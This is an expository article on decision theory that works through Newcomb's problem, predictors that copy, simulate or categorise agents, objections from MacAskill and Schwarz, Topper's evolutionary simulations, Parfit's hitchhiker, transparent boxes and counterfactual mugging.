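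Yudkowsky objects that Bob makes himself a special case by abandoning the diagram that worked for a thousand games. This objection is fairly weak on its own, because surgery on a causal diagram always treats doing something differently from seeing it. The passer-by who switches on a sprinkler also stops using the correlation between sprinklers and dry weather, and she is right to, because her reason for switching it on has nothing to do with the season. Bob's case is different because his decision remains tied to his copy's, whatever his reasons are.

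His more serious objection is that Bob imagines a world Bob can see is impossible. The copy ran Bob's computation, which returned "both boxes". To imagine taking only box B and finding it empty, Bob has to imagine that the same computation also returned "only box B", as if 678 × 987 could have one answer in Mongolia and another on Neptune. Two of the four outcomes in the standard payoff table, $0 and $1,001,000, require such a mismatch. The dominance argument needs both, since it compares $1,000,000 with $1,001,000 and $0 with $1,000. Without them, only $1,000,000 and $1,000 are left to compare. Yudkowsky and Soares repeated the objection in their 2017 paper, in a section on CDT's "impossible interventions".

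Yudkowsky concedes that TDT also involves imagining impossible worlds. But Andy doesn't yet know which of his two worlds is impossible, while Bob can see the contradiction as he imagines it. This difference is real, but it depends on Bob knowing how the predictor works. Without that knowledge, he couldn't see the contradiction, and his mistake would be harder to identify.

A causal decision theorist can also deny that she is imagining a contradiction. She can suppose, as in the test described earlier, that an outside force presses the button for her. If an intruder presses "only box B" for Bob, Bob gets nothing, and if one presses "both boxes" for Andy, Andy gets $1,001,000. Both cases are consistent because each computation still has a single output, even though the button pressed doesn't match that output.

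This answers the charge of inconsistency, but it means Bob chooses between the boxes by asking what would happen if his choice misfired. He has no reason to expect a misfire, and he knows that without one he will do whatever his copy did. Because the predictor runs an exact copy, that connection is the most reliable fact he has about the box, and he is ignoring it. Ignoring the connection may seem harmless when a predictor has only a vague idea of what he will do.

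### "If you're so rational, why aren't you rich?"

Andy leaves with $1,000,000 and Bob with $1,000, and one-boxers ask two-boxers why they aren't rich. In *Why Ain'cha Rich?*, Lewis replies for the two-boxers that they never had a choice about the million. Their opaque boxes were already empty when they chose, because "the riches were reserved for the irrational". He takes from Gibbard and Harper the moral that if someone is good at predicting behaviour and rewards predicted irrationality, irrational people will do well.

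James Joyce, a philosopher who defends CDT, has a character called Rachel give the reply in a passage quoted in Yudkowsky's *Newcomb's Problem and Regret of Rationality*. Rachel took the visible $1,000, while her friend Irene refused it and became a millionaire. Rachel readily admits that she would have been better off as the kind of person who refuses. But she wishes to be that kind of person only because she would then have Irene's options, and she does not endorse Irene's choice. She would take the extra $1,000 with either woman's options.

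Wells supports this in *Equal Opportunity and Newcomb's Problem* with a variant in which an observer puts the million in the opaque box if the player has blue eyes. Every month, blue-eyed Blue takes one box and gets $1,000,000, while Green, whose eyes are not blue, takes both and gets $1,000. Blue would get $1,000 more each month by taking both boxes, so nobody would conclude from his wealth that he chooses well. Wells then imagines that Newcomb's predictor scans the player's brain for some neural property that one-boxers tend to have. One-boxers would be rich because they have the property, just as Blue is rich because of his eyes.

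Yudkowsky replies that the predictor rewards a choice, not a trait or a style of reasoning. He can imagine a being that rewards people for a gene, or one that pays people only if they pick an option because it comes last alphabetically in English. But Newcomb's predictor fills box B for anyone it expects to take only that box, however they reach the decision. Rachel envies only Irene's choice, so Yudkowsky tells her to make the same one.

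Rachel would say that she could copy Irene's act but would not get Irene's million by doing so. That is a good answer if the predictor looked at her eyes, or at a neural property related to her decision only as the gene is to chewing gum, and in that case a TDT agent would also take both boxes. The answer is much weaker in Andy's case, because the experimenters respond only to the output of his computation. Taking one box every month would not turn Green's eyes blue, whereas box B is never empty for a player whose computation returns "only box B".

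Gallow, in *Riches and Rationality*, looks for a connection between wealth and rationality that a two-boxer could accept. He imagines a conversation between Erica, a one-boxer, and Chloe, a two-boxer, about a predictor that is right 90% of the time. Over many games, Erica would average $900,000 a game and Chloe $101,000. Chloe thinks the comparison is unfair because Erica has a million dollars in front of her far more often. She proposes comparing one-boxing with two-boxing within a single player's run of games.

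| | Average from one-boxing | Average from two-boxing |
|---|---|---|
| In Erica's games, where box B is full 90% of the time | $900,000 | $901,000 |
| In Chloe's games, where box B is full 10% of the time | $100,000 | $101,000 |

Two-boxing earns $1,000 more in each run. Erica points out that Chloe's test gives strange results elsewhere. Suppose a predictor that is right 80% of the time hides $100 behind whichever of two doors it expects the player not to open. If someone always opens the black door, black averages $20 and white would average $80, so opening black is irrational by Chloe's test. By the same reasoning, opening white is irrational for someone who always opens white. Chloe then revises her proposal so that it compares strategies, including those that pick a door at random.

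When the predictor runs an exact copy of Chloe, her test brings back the dispute about impossible worlds. Her copy takes both boxes in every game, so box B is always empty. The test is to work out how much she would have made by taking only box B in those same games. She would have made $0, but only in a world where her computation returns two different results or somebody else presses her button. So a person has to decide which suppositions are legitimate before deciding whether the comparison of bank balances is fair.

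Lewis reached a similar verdict and called the dispute a standoff. He had hoped that one-boxers would at least admit that a good enough predictor could make rational people poor, whatever rationality turns out to be. To test this, he imagined that the predictor instead promises a million for whichever choice EDT counts as irrational. But a credible promise of a million makes that choice good news, and so rational under EDT, which contradicts the setup. Unlike a two-boxer in Newcomb's problem, a believer in EDT can never foresee that she will lose out by being rational. She can therefore consistently treat wealth as evidence of good choices, while the two-boxer can consistently refuse to. *Richness and rationality* (2018) also concludes that the argument does not settle whether CDT is correct.

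Wells tries to settle the dispute with a game in which every player has the same opportunities. A fair coin decides whether a box holds a $6,000 cheque or a $4,000 bill, and the player can take the box for free or pay $3,000 for it. A predictor forecasts whether she will pay, then switches a light on or off depending on both the forecast and the contents of the box. Once a follower of EDT has seen the light, on or off, she thinks that paying would be better news. She foresees this, so she pays $2,000 to avoid looking, then takes the box for free, and loses $1,000 a game on average. A follower of CDT looks at the light, takes the box for free and gains $1,000 a game on average. This result is awkward for EDT but not for TDT, because the coin toss does not depend on the output of the agent's computation, so a TDT agent also takes the box for free.

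### The causal agent who may be the copy

Bob assumed that he was the original, but he couldn't know that. His copy heard the same recording, which was false for the copy because the experimenters had not yet decided whether to fill box B. The experimenters have to keep both from knowing which one they are, because a causal agent who knew she was the copy would take only box B to get it filled, while one who knew she was the original would take both boxes, and the prediction would be wrong.

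Scott Aaronson, in *The Ghost in the Quantum Turing Machine* (2013), calls this the only justification for one-boxing that makes sense to him. He argues that you could base your choice on anything, such as whether an obscure childhood friend's name had an even number of letters. To predict such choices reliably, the predictor must have a simulation of you so detailed that it amounts to a second you. For all you know, you are that simulation, in which case your choice causally affects what the predictor puts in the box.

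The possibility that you are the simulation also changes Schwarz's story about the friend who can see into box B. *Puzzles of Anthropic Reasoning Resolved Using Full Non-indexical Conditioning* suggests that, in that case, the friend may not be there. If he is there and understands the situation, he will advise you to take only box B, presumably because he may be in the simulation too.

*When to take one box, when to take two* (2026) points out that taking both boxes is no longer the dominant choice for someone who may be the copy. The table gives the original's winnings in each case.

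| The agent's situation | She takes only box B | She takes both boxes |
|---|---|---|
| She is the copy, and the original will take only box B | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| She is the copy, and the original will take both | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |
| She is the original, and the copy took only box B | $1,000,000 | $1,001,000 |
| She is the original, and the copy took both | $0 | $1,000 |

If she is the copy, taking only box B makes the original $1,000,000 richer, whatever the original does. If she is the original, it costs her $1,000. Let s be her probability of being the copy, and suppose that she cares only about the original's money. Under CDT, the advantage of one-boxing is:

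s × 1,000,000 − (1 − s) × 1,000

This is positive whenever s is greater than 1,000 / 1,001,000, or about 0.001. If there is one copy and one original, and she cannot tell which she is, s is presumably 1/2, and one-boxing is worth $499,500 more. *Thoughts on the transparent Newcomb's problem* makes the same point about a related puzzle, arguing that even a small chance of being in the simulation is enough to justify one-boxing when it can multiply the payoff by a thousand.

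The right value of s is less obvious if the predictor does not always run a simulation. In an example from *Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?* (2024), the predictor tosses a coin, fills the box at random if it lands heads, and simulates the agent if it lands tails, so it is right 75% of the time. If the agent thinks tails is still 50% likely when she faces the boxes, her chance of being the copy is 1/4. But the choice is made twice if the coin landed tails, once in the simulation and once in reality, and only once if it landed heads. If she gives each of these three possible choices equal weight, the chance of tails is 2/3 and her chance of being the copy is 1/3.

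With the usual prizes, she takes only box B on either view. But if box A held $400,000, an agent who always took only box B would average $750,000, and one who always took both would average $650,000. A causal agent who puts s at 1/3 would value taking only box B at about $67,000 more than taking both, so she would make the better choice. If she put s at 1/4, she would value it at $50,000 less and take both. So even when CDT can reach the best policy in this way, it may need the right theory of how to count copies. A TDT agent only needs to work out that setting her output to "only box B" raises the chance that box B is full from 25% to 75%, which is worth $500,000 and costs her the $400,000 in box A.

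CDT's route to one-boxing also depends on what the copy wants. The calculation above assumed that the agent would want the original to get the money even if she were the copy. Suppose instead that she cares only about herself, and that the experimenters will delete the copy as soon as it has chosen. The copy then gets nothing either way, and the advantage of one-boxing becomes:

s × 0 − (1 − s) × 1,000

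A selfish agent who follows causal decision theory expects to lose money by taking only box B unless she is certain that she is the copy, so she takes both boxes, and the original leaves with $1,000. A selfish TDT agent takes only box B. If she has a 50% chance of being the original, setting the output shared by the original and the copy to "only box B" gives her an expected $500,000, compared with $500 for "both boxes".

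The predictor could also simulate an agent who reasons exactly as she does but wants paperclips, and offer that agent boxes of paperclips instead of dollars. She knows that she wants dollars, so she knows she is not the simulation. Her s is therefore 0, and under CDT she takes both boxes. Under TDT she would take only box B, provided that she and the paperclip-lover count as running the same computation. Strictly speaking they do not, because Yudkowsky's definition of a computation includes its inputs, and the two agents have different wants.

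Yudkowsky faces a similar difficulty in the chewing-gum problem, where Mary asks whether Mary should chew gum and Norman asks whether Norman should. He treats these as a single computation because the questions become identical if each person asks, "Should I chew gum?" One could also treat the decisions about dollars and paperclips as a single computation, since all that matters to either agent is that one prize is a thousand times larger than the other. But the predictor is then no longer running an exact copy, and the agent has to judge how much two calculations can differ and still share a logical node.

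## The predictor uses a similar or simplified model

A predictor can be reliable without running a copy of the agent. Yudkowsky illustrates this with a story about the mathematician Carl Friedrich Gauss, whose schoolteacher told him to add up the numbers from 1 to 100, expecting him to do one addition after another. Gauss saw at once that the answer was 5,050, presumably because the numbers form fifty pairs that each add up to 101. He skipped nearly all the steps of the slow method but was still bound to get the same result. A predictor might likewise find a quick way to work out what a slow thinker will decide.

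Suppose that Andy, the man whose mind runs on a computer, will choose in a room with green walls. The predictor runs a million simulations of him in rooms of other colours, and 999 in every 1,000 take only box B. None of the simulations exactly matches Andy in the green room, because each sees a different colour. But wall colour is irrelevant to which boxes he should take, so the predictor can be 99.9% confident that the real Andy will take only box B. The method would fail if Andy knew that only the real room was green, because a simulated Andy in a blue room would then know he was a simulation and might reason differently.

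If the colour makes no difference, the predictor can leave it out of the model, along with the temperature and the lighting. The model may be far simpler than Andy. Drivers similarly predict where other cars will go without modelling anyone's brain. Yudkowsky accepts that some people might be so undecided that a tiny disturbance would tip them either way. A predictor might then find that 70% of its simulations of such a person did one thing and 30% did the other. But people tend to have strong opinions about Newcomb's problem, and he doubts that random fluctuations in the brain produce them.

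### Three ways to draw the prediction

If the predictor's shortcut provably gives the same answer as Andy's own reasoning, Yudkowsky represents both with a single logical node. When A implies B and not-A implies not-B, the two statements must have the same probability, so there is no reason to give them separate nodes. Andy then chooses exactly as he would if the predictor had copied him.

Most shortcuts are less certain than Gauss's. Yudkowsky compares them to the Rabin–Miller test, a quick check for prime numbers. A composite number passes one round of the test at most a quarter of the time, so the chance that it passes ten independent rounds is less than one in a million. For a predictor that is usually right, he uses the arrow with a probability of error mentioned earlier. The arrow runs from the agent's computation to the prediction because a change in how Andy decides would lead the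 predictor to change its model, while a change in the model would not affect Andy. Yudkowsky admits that this treatment is somewhat ad hoc, and he would abandon it if it ever led an agent to imagine a world she could see was inconsistent.

The agent may also be unsure which method the predictor uses. In that case she adds a gating variable, which determines whether the prediction depends on her computation or on something else, such as a coin toss. When she sets her output by surgery, she keeps the gating variable's probabilities fixed and averages over its values.

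An imperfect predictor weakens one of Yudkowsky's arguments against CDT. He objected that Bob, facing an exact copy of himself, imagines one computation returning two results. If the predictor uses a rough model, Bob can consistently imagine taking only box B and finding it empty, because the model may have been wrong about him. Schwarz, in *On Functional Decision Theory*, denies that causal decision theorists imagine anything impossible even in the ordinary problem. He says that when they ask what would happen if someone took one box, they imagine a case in which her decision function does return "one box". Yudkowsky answers that an agent should give no weight to logically impossible worlds and little weight to logically improbable ones. But a causal agent can agree that a mismatch between the prediction and her choice is improbable and still hold the contents of the box fixed while she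 compares her acts, so the disagreement is again about which suppositions an agent should use.

### How accurate the predictor has to be

Suppose the predictor is right with probability p, whichever choice the agent makes. Under TDT, one-boxing is worth 1,000,000p and two-boxing is worth 1,000 + 1,000,000(1 − p). One-boxing is better whenever p is above 0.5005, the same threshold as under EDT.

| Predictor's accuracy | One-boxing | Two-boxing |
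|---|---|---|
| 50.05% | $500,500 | $500,500 |
| 60% | $600,000 | $401,000 |
| 90% | $900,000 | $101,000 |
| 99.9% | $999,000 | $2,000 |

Nozick presumed that at an accuracy of 60% everyone would take both boxes. The statistician Radford Neal, in *When to take one box, when to take two*, thinks many people would still take one. The accuracy needed to favor taking one box depends on the prizes. If box A held $100,000, the predictor would have to be right more than 55% of the time.

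A gating variable gives another way to do the calculation. Let q be the probability that the prediction follows the agent's computation exactly. With probability 1 − q, the prediction is independent of her, and box B is full with some probability b.

One-boxing: 1,000,000q + 1,000,000(1 − q)b

Two-boxing: 1,000,000(1 − q)b + 1,000

The terms containing b are the same for both choices, so one-boxing is better whenever q is above 0.001. An agent who thinks the predictor has a 1% chance of modeling her accurately and a 99% chance of being a fraud that fills boxes at random should take only box B. The two thresholds agree, because a predictor that follows her computation with probability 0.001 and otherwise tosses a fair coin is right 50.05% of the time.

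The value of q matters more than the predictor's overall record. Robert Stalnaker, whose recollection Neal quotes, at first assumed that nearly everyone would take both boxes, so a predictor could be right about 90% of the time by predicting two-boxing for everybody. He was wrong about how people choose, but such a predictor is possible in principle. It would have a good record but a q of zero, and a TDT agent who understood how it worked would take both boxes.

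### Predictors that sort people into categories

In *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory* (2019), the philosopher William MacAskill objects that most predictors would not need to model the agent's reasoning. His target is FDT, but the objection applies equally to TDT. For example, a predictor might rely only on the agent's nationality, because Scots tend to one-box and the English tend to two-box. Her nationality, like the gene in the chewing-gum problem, does not depend on what her computation returns, so under either theory it seems that she should take both boxes. MacAskill thinks this undermines FDT, because one-boxing in Newcomb's problem was supposed to motivate the theory, and the case for one-boxing never seemed to depend on how the predictor worked.

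Abram Demski, who defends theories of this kind, suggested to MacAskill that FDT could accept two-boxing in such cases. That is the consistent answer, since it would be odd to chew the gum and then give up $1,000 because of a predictor that had only looked at a passport. The drawback is that a long record of correct predictions is no longer enough to justify one-boxing, because the agent also needs some idea of what produced the record.

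MacAskill also mentions a predictor that knows how the agent has acted in the past. Two-boxing is less clearly right in this case. If the agent faced the same problem last year and reached her answer by the same reasoning, the record of that choice is like a note of what a calculator once displayed for 678 × 987. A predictor that uses that record makes a prediction that depends on her computation, even though it doesn't simulate her.

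Neal works out in detail how a predictor could work without futuristic technology by sorting people into categories. In one of his examples, 80% of people belong to a category in which 5% would one-box, and the other 20% belong to one in which 55% would. If the predictor always guesses the majority choice in a person's category, it correctly predicts 73% of one-boxers and 89% of two-boxers. To be equally accurate for both groups, it can predict one-boxing for everyone in the smaller category and a random 13.9% of the larger one, which makes it right 77% of the time. To collect the statistics, the predictor would have to lie to its early subjects about its accuracy.

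A 1992 experiment by the psychologists Shafir and Tversky, which Neal discusses, suggests that such accuracy is attainable. They told 40 people that a computer program, which did not actually exist, had predicted their choice from their answers to earlier questions, and 65% took one box. Shafir and Tversky later found that a simple rule based on those answers would have correctly predicted the choices of 70% of the one-boxers and 71% of the two-boxers. These figures probably overstate how well the rule would do with new people, because they chose it to fit the same 40.

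Neal argues that a player should take both boxes when the predictor relies on categories of people, and he supports this with a simpler case. A predictor fills box B for everyone in Toronto if most Torontonians would take one box, and for nobody if most would take two. A player learns that the majority is 80%, but not which choice it favours. If she considers herself typical, her choice has an 80% chance of matching the majority's, so EDT recommends taking only box B. Yet either every player finds the million or none does, and in both cases two-boxers leave with $1,000 more than one-boxers, so the usual objection that two-boxers end up poorer does not apply.

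A TDT agent's best choice in Toronto depends on how many other Torontonians decide by the same computation. Suppose that 60% do, and that another 20% would take one box in any case. If her computation returns "one box", 80% of the city one-boxes and box B is full. If it returns "both boxes", only 20% one-box and box B is empty. So she takes only box B, but she would take both boxes if nobody else shared her computation. The question about wealth arises here too, but the comparison is now between whole cities instead of neighbours. The same reasoning about shared computations applies to MacAskill's Scots, because a predictor can only know what Scots tend to do by observing some of them, and they may have reasoned as she does.

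Neal argues more generally that a player who knew every causal link between her choice and the predictor's data would clearly do best to take both boxes, and so should take both even if she doesn't know them. He imagines a town of Norwegians and Italians, where the links might run through the books people have read, their religion or their relatives. The argument is convincing for links of that kind, and a TDT agent would agree. It doesn't work for people who share a computation, because their choices, like the screens of Yudkowsky's calculators, stay correlated even for someone who knows all the causes.

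Neal also thinks that a predictor could be almost perfect only by simulating people's thoughts, in which case a causal agent may take one box because she might be the simulation. He concludes that CDT gives the right answer in every realistic version of the problem. His conclusion depends on there being no highly accurate predictor that works by a shortcut, and Yudkowsky thinks there could be one. If a predictor were right 999 times in 1,000 using a model too simple to have experiences, a causal agent would know that she was not the model. She would take both boxes and get $2,000 on average.

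### What counts as the same computation

The Toronto example assumes that there is a fact about how many people run the agent's computation. The economist Robin Hanson denied this in *What Program Are You?*, a 2009 post on LessWrong. One can describe any physical object as a program running on data, but there are many ways to divide the object into program and data. At one extreme, everything in the universe runs the same program, the laws of physics, on different data. At the other, every distinct physical state is its own program with no data. How many people run the agent's program depends on which division one chooses.

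TDT does not strictly need an answer to Hanson's question, because two different programs can depend on the same result. Gauss and his teacher, for example, used different methods, but their answers still had to agree. The agent only needs to know how the prediction would vary with her output, which is a narrower question but still a hard one when the model is only roughly like her. *Cheating Death in Damascus* (Levinstein and Soares, 2020) bases FDT on "subjunctive dependence", in which several implementations of one mathematical function must give identical results. It is not obvious how to extend this to a predictor that runs a different, simpler function and is usually right.

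MacAskill makes Hanson's point with two calculators. One is ordinary, and the other, from a foreign country, shows a minus sign exactly when the first does not. The two run the same algorithm if the foreign convention for the sign is the reverse of ours, and different algorithms if the sign means the same in both countries. MacAskill thinks nothing in the machines themselves could determine which is true, and concludes that there is also no fact about whether a predictor has run the agent's algorithm.

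A defender can reply that the meaning of the sign is irrelevant. Both screens depend on the same sum, so someone who knows how both machines are built and sees 7 on one screen can infer that the other shows −7, whatever either country takes that to mean. Similarly, it makes no difference to the agent whether the predictor writes "1" or "2" for one-boxing, as long as the money goes into the box when her computation returns "one box".

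MacAskill raises a more troublesome version of the objection. On most accounts of physical computation, a great many processes carry out a great many computations at once, because their states can be matched to computations in so many ways. Some part of the American economy might happen to match the agent's decision procedure, and she would then have to suppose that the economy changes along with her choice. One could exclude such matches by requiring that someone who learned the agent's output could use the match to infer something new about the economy. This would rule out a match that can only be constructed after working out what both the agent and the economy do. The restriction is sensible, but neither TDT nor FDT includes a worked-out version of it.

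MacAskill also argues that FDT makes the right choice depend on trivial details. Suppose a brain lesion inclines people to one-box and also, through some blind mechanism, causes money to appear in box B. FDT recommends taking both boxes. If a person instead looks at the lesion and puts in the money, MacAskill expects a follower of FDT to switch to one-boxing, and he finds this difference arbitrary. He then imagines making the blind mechanism gradually more complicated until it is a full predictor, so that at some point a tiny physical change must change FDT's recommendation.

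An onlooker who merely checks for a lesion is responding to a cause of the agent's computation, not to its output, so a TDT agent would take both boxes with or without the onlooker. In the gradual series, TDT's advice flips at some point, but every theory that compares expected utilities has such tipping points. EDT's advice flips as the predictor's accuracy passes 50.05%, which is harmless because the two options are worth almost the same on either side of that point. TDT's flip is equally harmless if the prediction comes to depend on the agent's output gradually. But if each mechanism either runs the relevant computation or does not, the flip is a problem, because the value of one-boxing would jump by up to $1,000,000 at a single step. An agent who is unsure where the step lies can smooth out the jump with a gating variable, but MacAskill would ask what she is unsure about if there is no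 fact about where it lies.

In reply to MacAskill's essay, Demski said that FDT was partly meant as an umbrella term for several related theories, so some of its vagueness was deliberate. He added that the problems behind the indeterminacy affect other decision theories too, and that FDT is at least an attempt to address them. He considers UDT a clearer statement of the central idea because it has a definite standard of success: a policy's expected utility before the agent has observed anything. He grants that this standard does not cover uncertainty about logic, which is where the question of similar computations arises.

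Schwarz worries about how much else an agent should vary when she supposes that FDT recommends a different act. Suppose that FDT recommends one act in one problem and a different act in another. If she can't hold the second recommendation fixed while she varies the first, she may choose an act because of the benefits of a different act in a different situation. Schwarz gives the example of a man deciding whether to have children. Children would make him miserable, but he has reason to think that his father faced exactly the same choice and followed FDT. If FDT advised against having children, he would probably never have been born, and he would rather exist miserably than not exist. So FDT advises him to have children, and he is worse off than a follower of CDT.

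A commenter replied that the example leads to a regress. The father could reason this way only if the grandfather had faced the same choice, and so on back to some first ancestor, who had no such reason to have children and would have declined. Schwarz answered that he had meant only that the father's choice would probably match the son's. The story is still odd, because the two men's problems are identical only if the father's own father also followed FDT. But a milder form of the objection still holds, because an agent who identifies her computation more loosely with other people's will count more of their past decisions as depending on hers.

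### Whether following the theory pays

Yudkowsky and Soares largely defend FDT on the grounds that its followers get more of what they want. Schwarz replies that this depends on how one measures results. He accepts that selfish followers of FDT may do better in a world like ours if one compares agents across their whole lives. But when two agents face the same boxes with the same contents, the follower of CDT does better. And if somebody set out to punish followers of FDT, nobody should want to follow it.

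Defenders reply to the last point that such a world would be unfair. One, commenting on *Functional decision theory not even wrong also wrong*, notes that one can invent a world that punishes the followers of any theory, so the possibility counts against none of them. Yudkowsky and Soares accordingly claim that FDT does better only in fair problems, where the outcome depends on what the agent does or would do. Schwarz objects that a causal decision theorist would not call Newcomb's problem fair, since the payoff also depends on what is in box B, which the agent cannot control. He sees no definition of fairness that favours FDT without assuming what it is meant to prove.

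MacAskill suggests that the two sides are evaluating different things. CDT and EDT are standards for judging acts, whereas the claim that followers of FDT prosper is about which procedure is best to have. A causal decision theorist can judge both acts and procedures by her own standard. She can say that betraying a partner is right on a particular occasion, but that it is better to be a cooperative person because other people can often tell who is. Schwarz adds that an engineer could get much of the benefit by building a causal agent that cares about others. Such an agent would still take both boxes in Newcomb's problem, but he thinks such situations almost never arise.

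Topper (2020), in *Functional Decision Theory in an Evolutionary Environment*, tried to settle the question of results by simulating populations of programs that played games over many generations. In each generation, 1% of the programs reproduced, 1% died, and 0.1% changed type at random. Programs with higher scores were more likely to reproduce and less likely to die.

One game was a prisoner's dilemma, in which each player does better by defecting but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. Each player scored 7 if both cooperated and 4 if both defected, while a lone defector scored 10 and the other player 1. The 10,000 players began as equal numbers of unconditional cooperators, unconditional defectors (representing CDT) and followers of FDT. Before each round, each player received a signal of the opponent's type that was correct 90% of the time. The FDT players cooperated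 only when the signal indicated another FDT player. Their expected score in the first generation was 6.8 points a round, against 6.1 for the defectors and 3.1 for the cooperators, and over time they took over the population. A signal accuracy of about 65% was enough for them to win, but at 60% or less they always defected and did no better than CDT.

Topper also ran a version of Newcomb's problem in which the players could see into both boxes, with prizes of 10,000 and 1,000 and a predictor that was right 99% of the time. FDT took over within 200 generations, even when every player started with CDT. With random prizes and a random accuracy above 50%, FDT quickly became dominant in three of six runs, and the lowest accuracy in those three was 68.9%.

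In the third game, players had to guess two-thirds of the average guess. With equal numbers of random, CDT and FDT players, the CDT players guessed 23.68 and the FDT players guessed 21.05, which was exactly two-thirds of the average. The population settled at about 78% FDT and 22% CDT. But Topper had designed the CDT players to leave one another out of their calculations, which he admits is a rather shallow model of causal reasoning. A CDT agent can forecast what other CDT agents will guess.

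The simulations confirm that agents disposed to cooperate or one-box do better when others can detect that disposition, even if they detect it only moderately well. Schwarz and MacAskill can accept that, because their dispute is about which act is right after the prediction has been made. The prisoner's dilemma results also depend on which types of player Topper included. His signal depends on a player's type rather than the player's decision, so one could add a mimic that sends the FDT signal and always defects. Against an FDT player, a mimic would score 10 when the signal was read correctly and 4 otherwise, for an average of 9.4. A single mimic in Topper's starting population would score about 7.8 points a round on average, a full point more than the FDT players.

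## The agent sees the result of the prediction before choosing

In the problems so far, the agent chose without knowing what the predictor had forecast. If she sees the result first, her choice gives her no further evidence about it, so an EDT agent loses her reason to one-box. A TDT agent may still have a reason to one-box if the result she saw depends on how she decides.

### Parfit's hitchhiker

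A perfectly selfish driver finds an equally selfish agent dying of thirst in the desert. He will take her to town only if he expects her to pay him $100 from a cash machine when they arrive. Nobody can make her pay, but he is extremely good at reading faces. The problem is named after the philosopher Derek Parfit, and Yudkowsky casts the driver as Paul Ekman, a psychologist known for his work on facial expressions.

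A follower of CDT knows that once she is in town, she will have no motive to pay. She promises to pay anyway, but the driver sees that she is lying and leaves her to die. A follower of EDT would not pay either, because once in town she would already know that she was safe, and paying would be evidence only that she would lose $100. The driver can foresee this too, so he also leaves her to die.

In *Timeless Decision Theory and Meta-Circular Decision Theory*, Yudkowsky argues that a TDT agent pays. When she sets the output of her computation by surgery, she recomputes everything downstream of it, including what she has already observed. Her arrival in town is downstream because it depended on the driver's forecast, which depended on how she decides. So even at the cash machine, she reasons that if her computation had returned "refuse", she would still be in the desert.

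Suppose she values her life at $1,000,000 and the driver is right 99% of the time. If she sets her output to "pay", her expected payoff is 0.99 × $999,900 = $989,901. If she sets it to "refuse", it is 0.01 × $1,000,000 = $10,000. A causal agent who has reached town treats her rescue as settled and compares $999,900 with $1,000,000.

The TDT agent doesn't need to have promised anything or bound herself in advance. Yudkowsky says she would pay even if the driver had judged her without her knowledge, as long as she had good reason to think he had predicted her choice and not just guessed.

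It is strange to choose in town by imagining oneself back in the desert. If the driver never makes mistakes, the TDT agent has the same defence as Andy had against an exact copy of himself, because no agent could reach town and then refuse to pay. But a driver who is right 99% of the time sometimes rescues people who will not pay. A causal agent can consistently suppose that she is one of them and may as well keep the $100.

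Yudkowsky had already made the claim in *Ingredients of Timeless Decision Theory*, which lists the hitchhiker among the problems that TDT solves and on which both CDT and EDT lose. The agent also pays in a 2010 post, *What is Wei Dai’s Updateless Decision Theory?*, but there she follows UDT and never takes her arrival in town as given. TDT's way of reaching the answer is less secure because it requires a rule for deciding which of her observations to recompute, and the rule Yudkowsky first offered recomputed too much.

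### Two transparent boxes

In a version of Newcomb's problem from Gary Drescher's book *Good and Real*, the agent can see into box B. The predictor puts in the $1,000,000 only if it expects her to take box B alone whether B looks full or empty, and it is wrong 1% of the time. She can respond in four ways.

| Her policy | Chance that B is full | Average payoff |
|---|---|---|
| Take only B, full or empty | 99% | $990,000 |
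| Take both, full or empty | 1% | $11,000 |
| Take only B if it is full, both if it is empty | 1% | $10,990 |
| Take both if B is full, only B if it is empty | 1% | $10,010 |

Under the best policy, the agent sees an empty box in one game in a hundred, but still takes it and leaves the $1,000 behind. This costs her an average of $10 a game. If she planned to take the $1,000 in those cases, the predictor would usually foresee it, and her average winnings would fall by $979,010.

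The condition "whether B looks full or empty" keeps the problem consistent. If the predictor only had to match her actual choice, an agent who took both boxes when B was full and only B when it was empty would make either prediction wrong. Drescher also describes a simpler rule, in which the predictor simulates her seeing a full box and fills the real one if the simulated agent takes only B. Under that rule, she can safely take both boxes if she finds B empty.

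According to *Thoughts on the transparent Newcomb's problem*, the usual view is that followers of both CDT and EDT take two boxes here and miss out on the million. Schwarz thinks they are right to take both. In *On Functional Decision Theory* he accepts that almost everyone who takes one box leaves with a million and that most people who take two leave with $1,000, but he points out that anyone who can see into the boxes is guaranteed $1,000 more by taking both. However, he reports that many of the one-boxers in one of his undergraduate classes agreed, after some discussion, that their reasoning also supported one-boxing with transparent boxes. They had been persuaded by the benefit of being committed to one-boxing, and few had relied on EDT.

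A TDT agent who sees that box B is full is in a similar position to Parfit's hitchhiker once he has reached town. She reasons that B would probably have been empty if her computation had returned "both boxes", so she takes only B. The case where she sees that B is empty is harder, because although the contents of B still depend on how she decides, Yudkowsky's definition of a computation includes its input. Deciding after seeing an empty box and deciding after seeing a full one are therefore different computations, and the prediction depends on both.

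Suppose she sees that B is empty and assumes that she would have taken only B if it had been full. Then setting her output to "only B" is worth $990,000, and setting it to "both" is worth $10,990. But if she assumes that she would have taken both boxes if B had been full, "only B" is worth $10,010 and "both" is worth $11,000. An agent who always takes both boxes therefore can't do better by changing one response at a time, although she could gain $979,000 by changing both together. Yudkowsky acknowledged a difficulty of this kind in 2010. He wrote that an agent who has seen an effect of her own decision may need to choose a whole set of conditional responses at once, and he counted this among the open issues for his theory.

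### Counterfactual mugging

Vladimir Nesov, a contributor to LessWrong, devised a problem in which the agent has no influence over what she sees. Omega, which is known to be honest, tells her that it tossed a fair coin and the coin landed heads. It asks her for $1,000, and says that it would have given her $1,000,000 on tails, but only if it had predicted that she would hand over the $1,000 on heads.

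If Omega predicts perfectly, a policy of paying is worth 0.5 × $1,000,000 − 0.5 × $1,000 = $499,500 before the toss, and a policy of refusing is worth nothing. Yudkowsky thought it obvious that the agent should pay, because an agent who expected many such encounters would rewrite herself to pay. But he said in July 2009 that he had no general theory that gave this answer.

TDT's treatment of the hitchhiker doesn't apply here, because the coin toss doesn't depend on the agent's output. If she sets her output to "refuse", the coin still shows heads, so she keeps $1,000 and loses nothing. Setting it to "pay" also changes the prediction, but Omega acts on the prediction only after tails.

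| Problem | What she has seen | Does it depend on how she decides? | What she does under TDT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parfit's hitchhiker | She is in town | Yes | Pays $100 |
| Transparent boxes, B full | The million is there | Yes | Takes only B |
| Counterfactual mugging | The coin landed heads | No | Refuses, in the natural diagram |

Yudkowsky wrote that he wanted to decide as if he did not know how the coin had landed, then act on that decision even though he did know. He lacked a formal way to make his choice after learning the result follow the choice he would have made before learning it, using the probabilities he held then.

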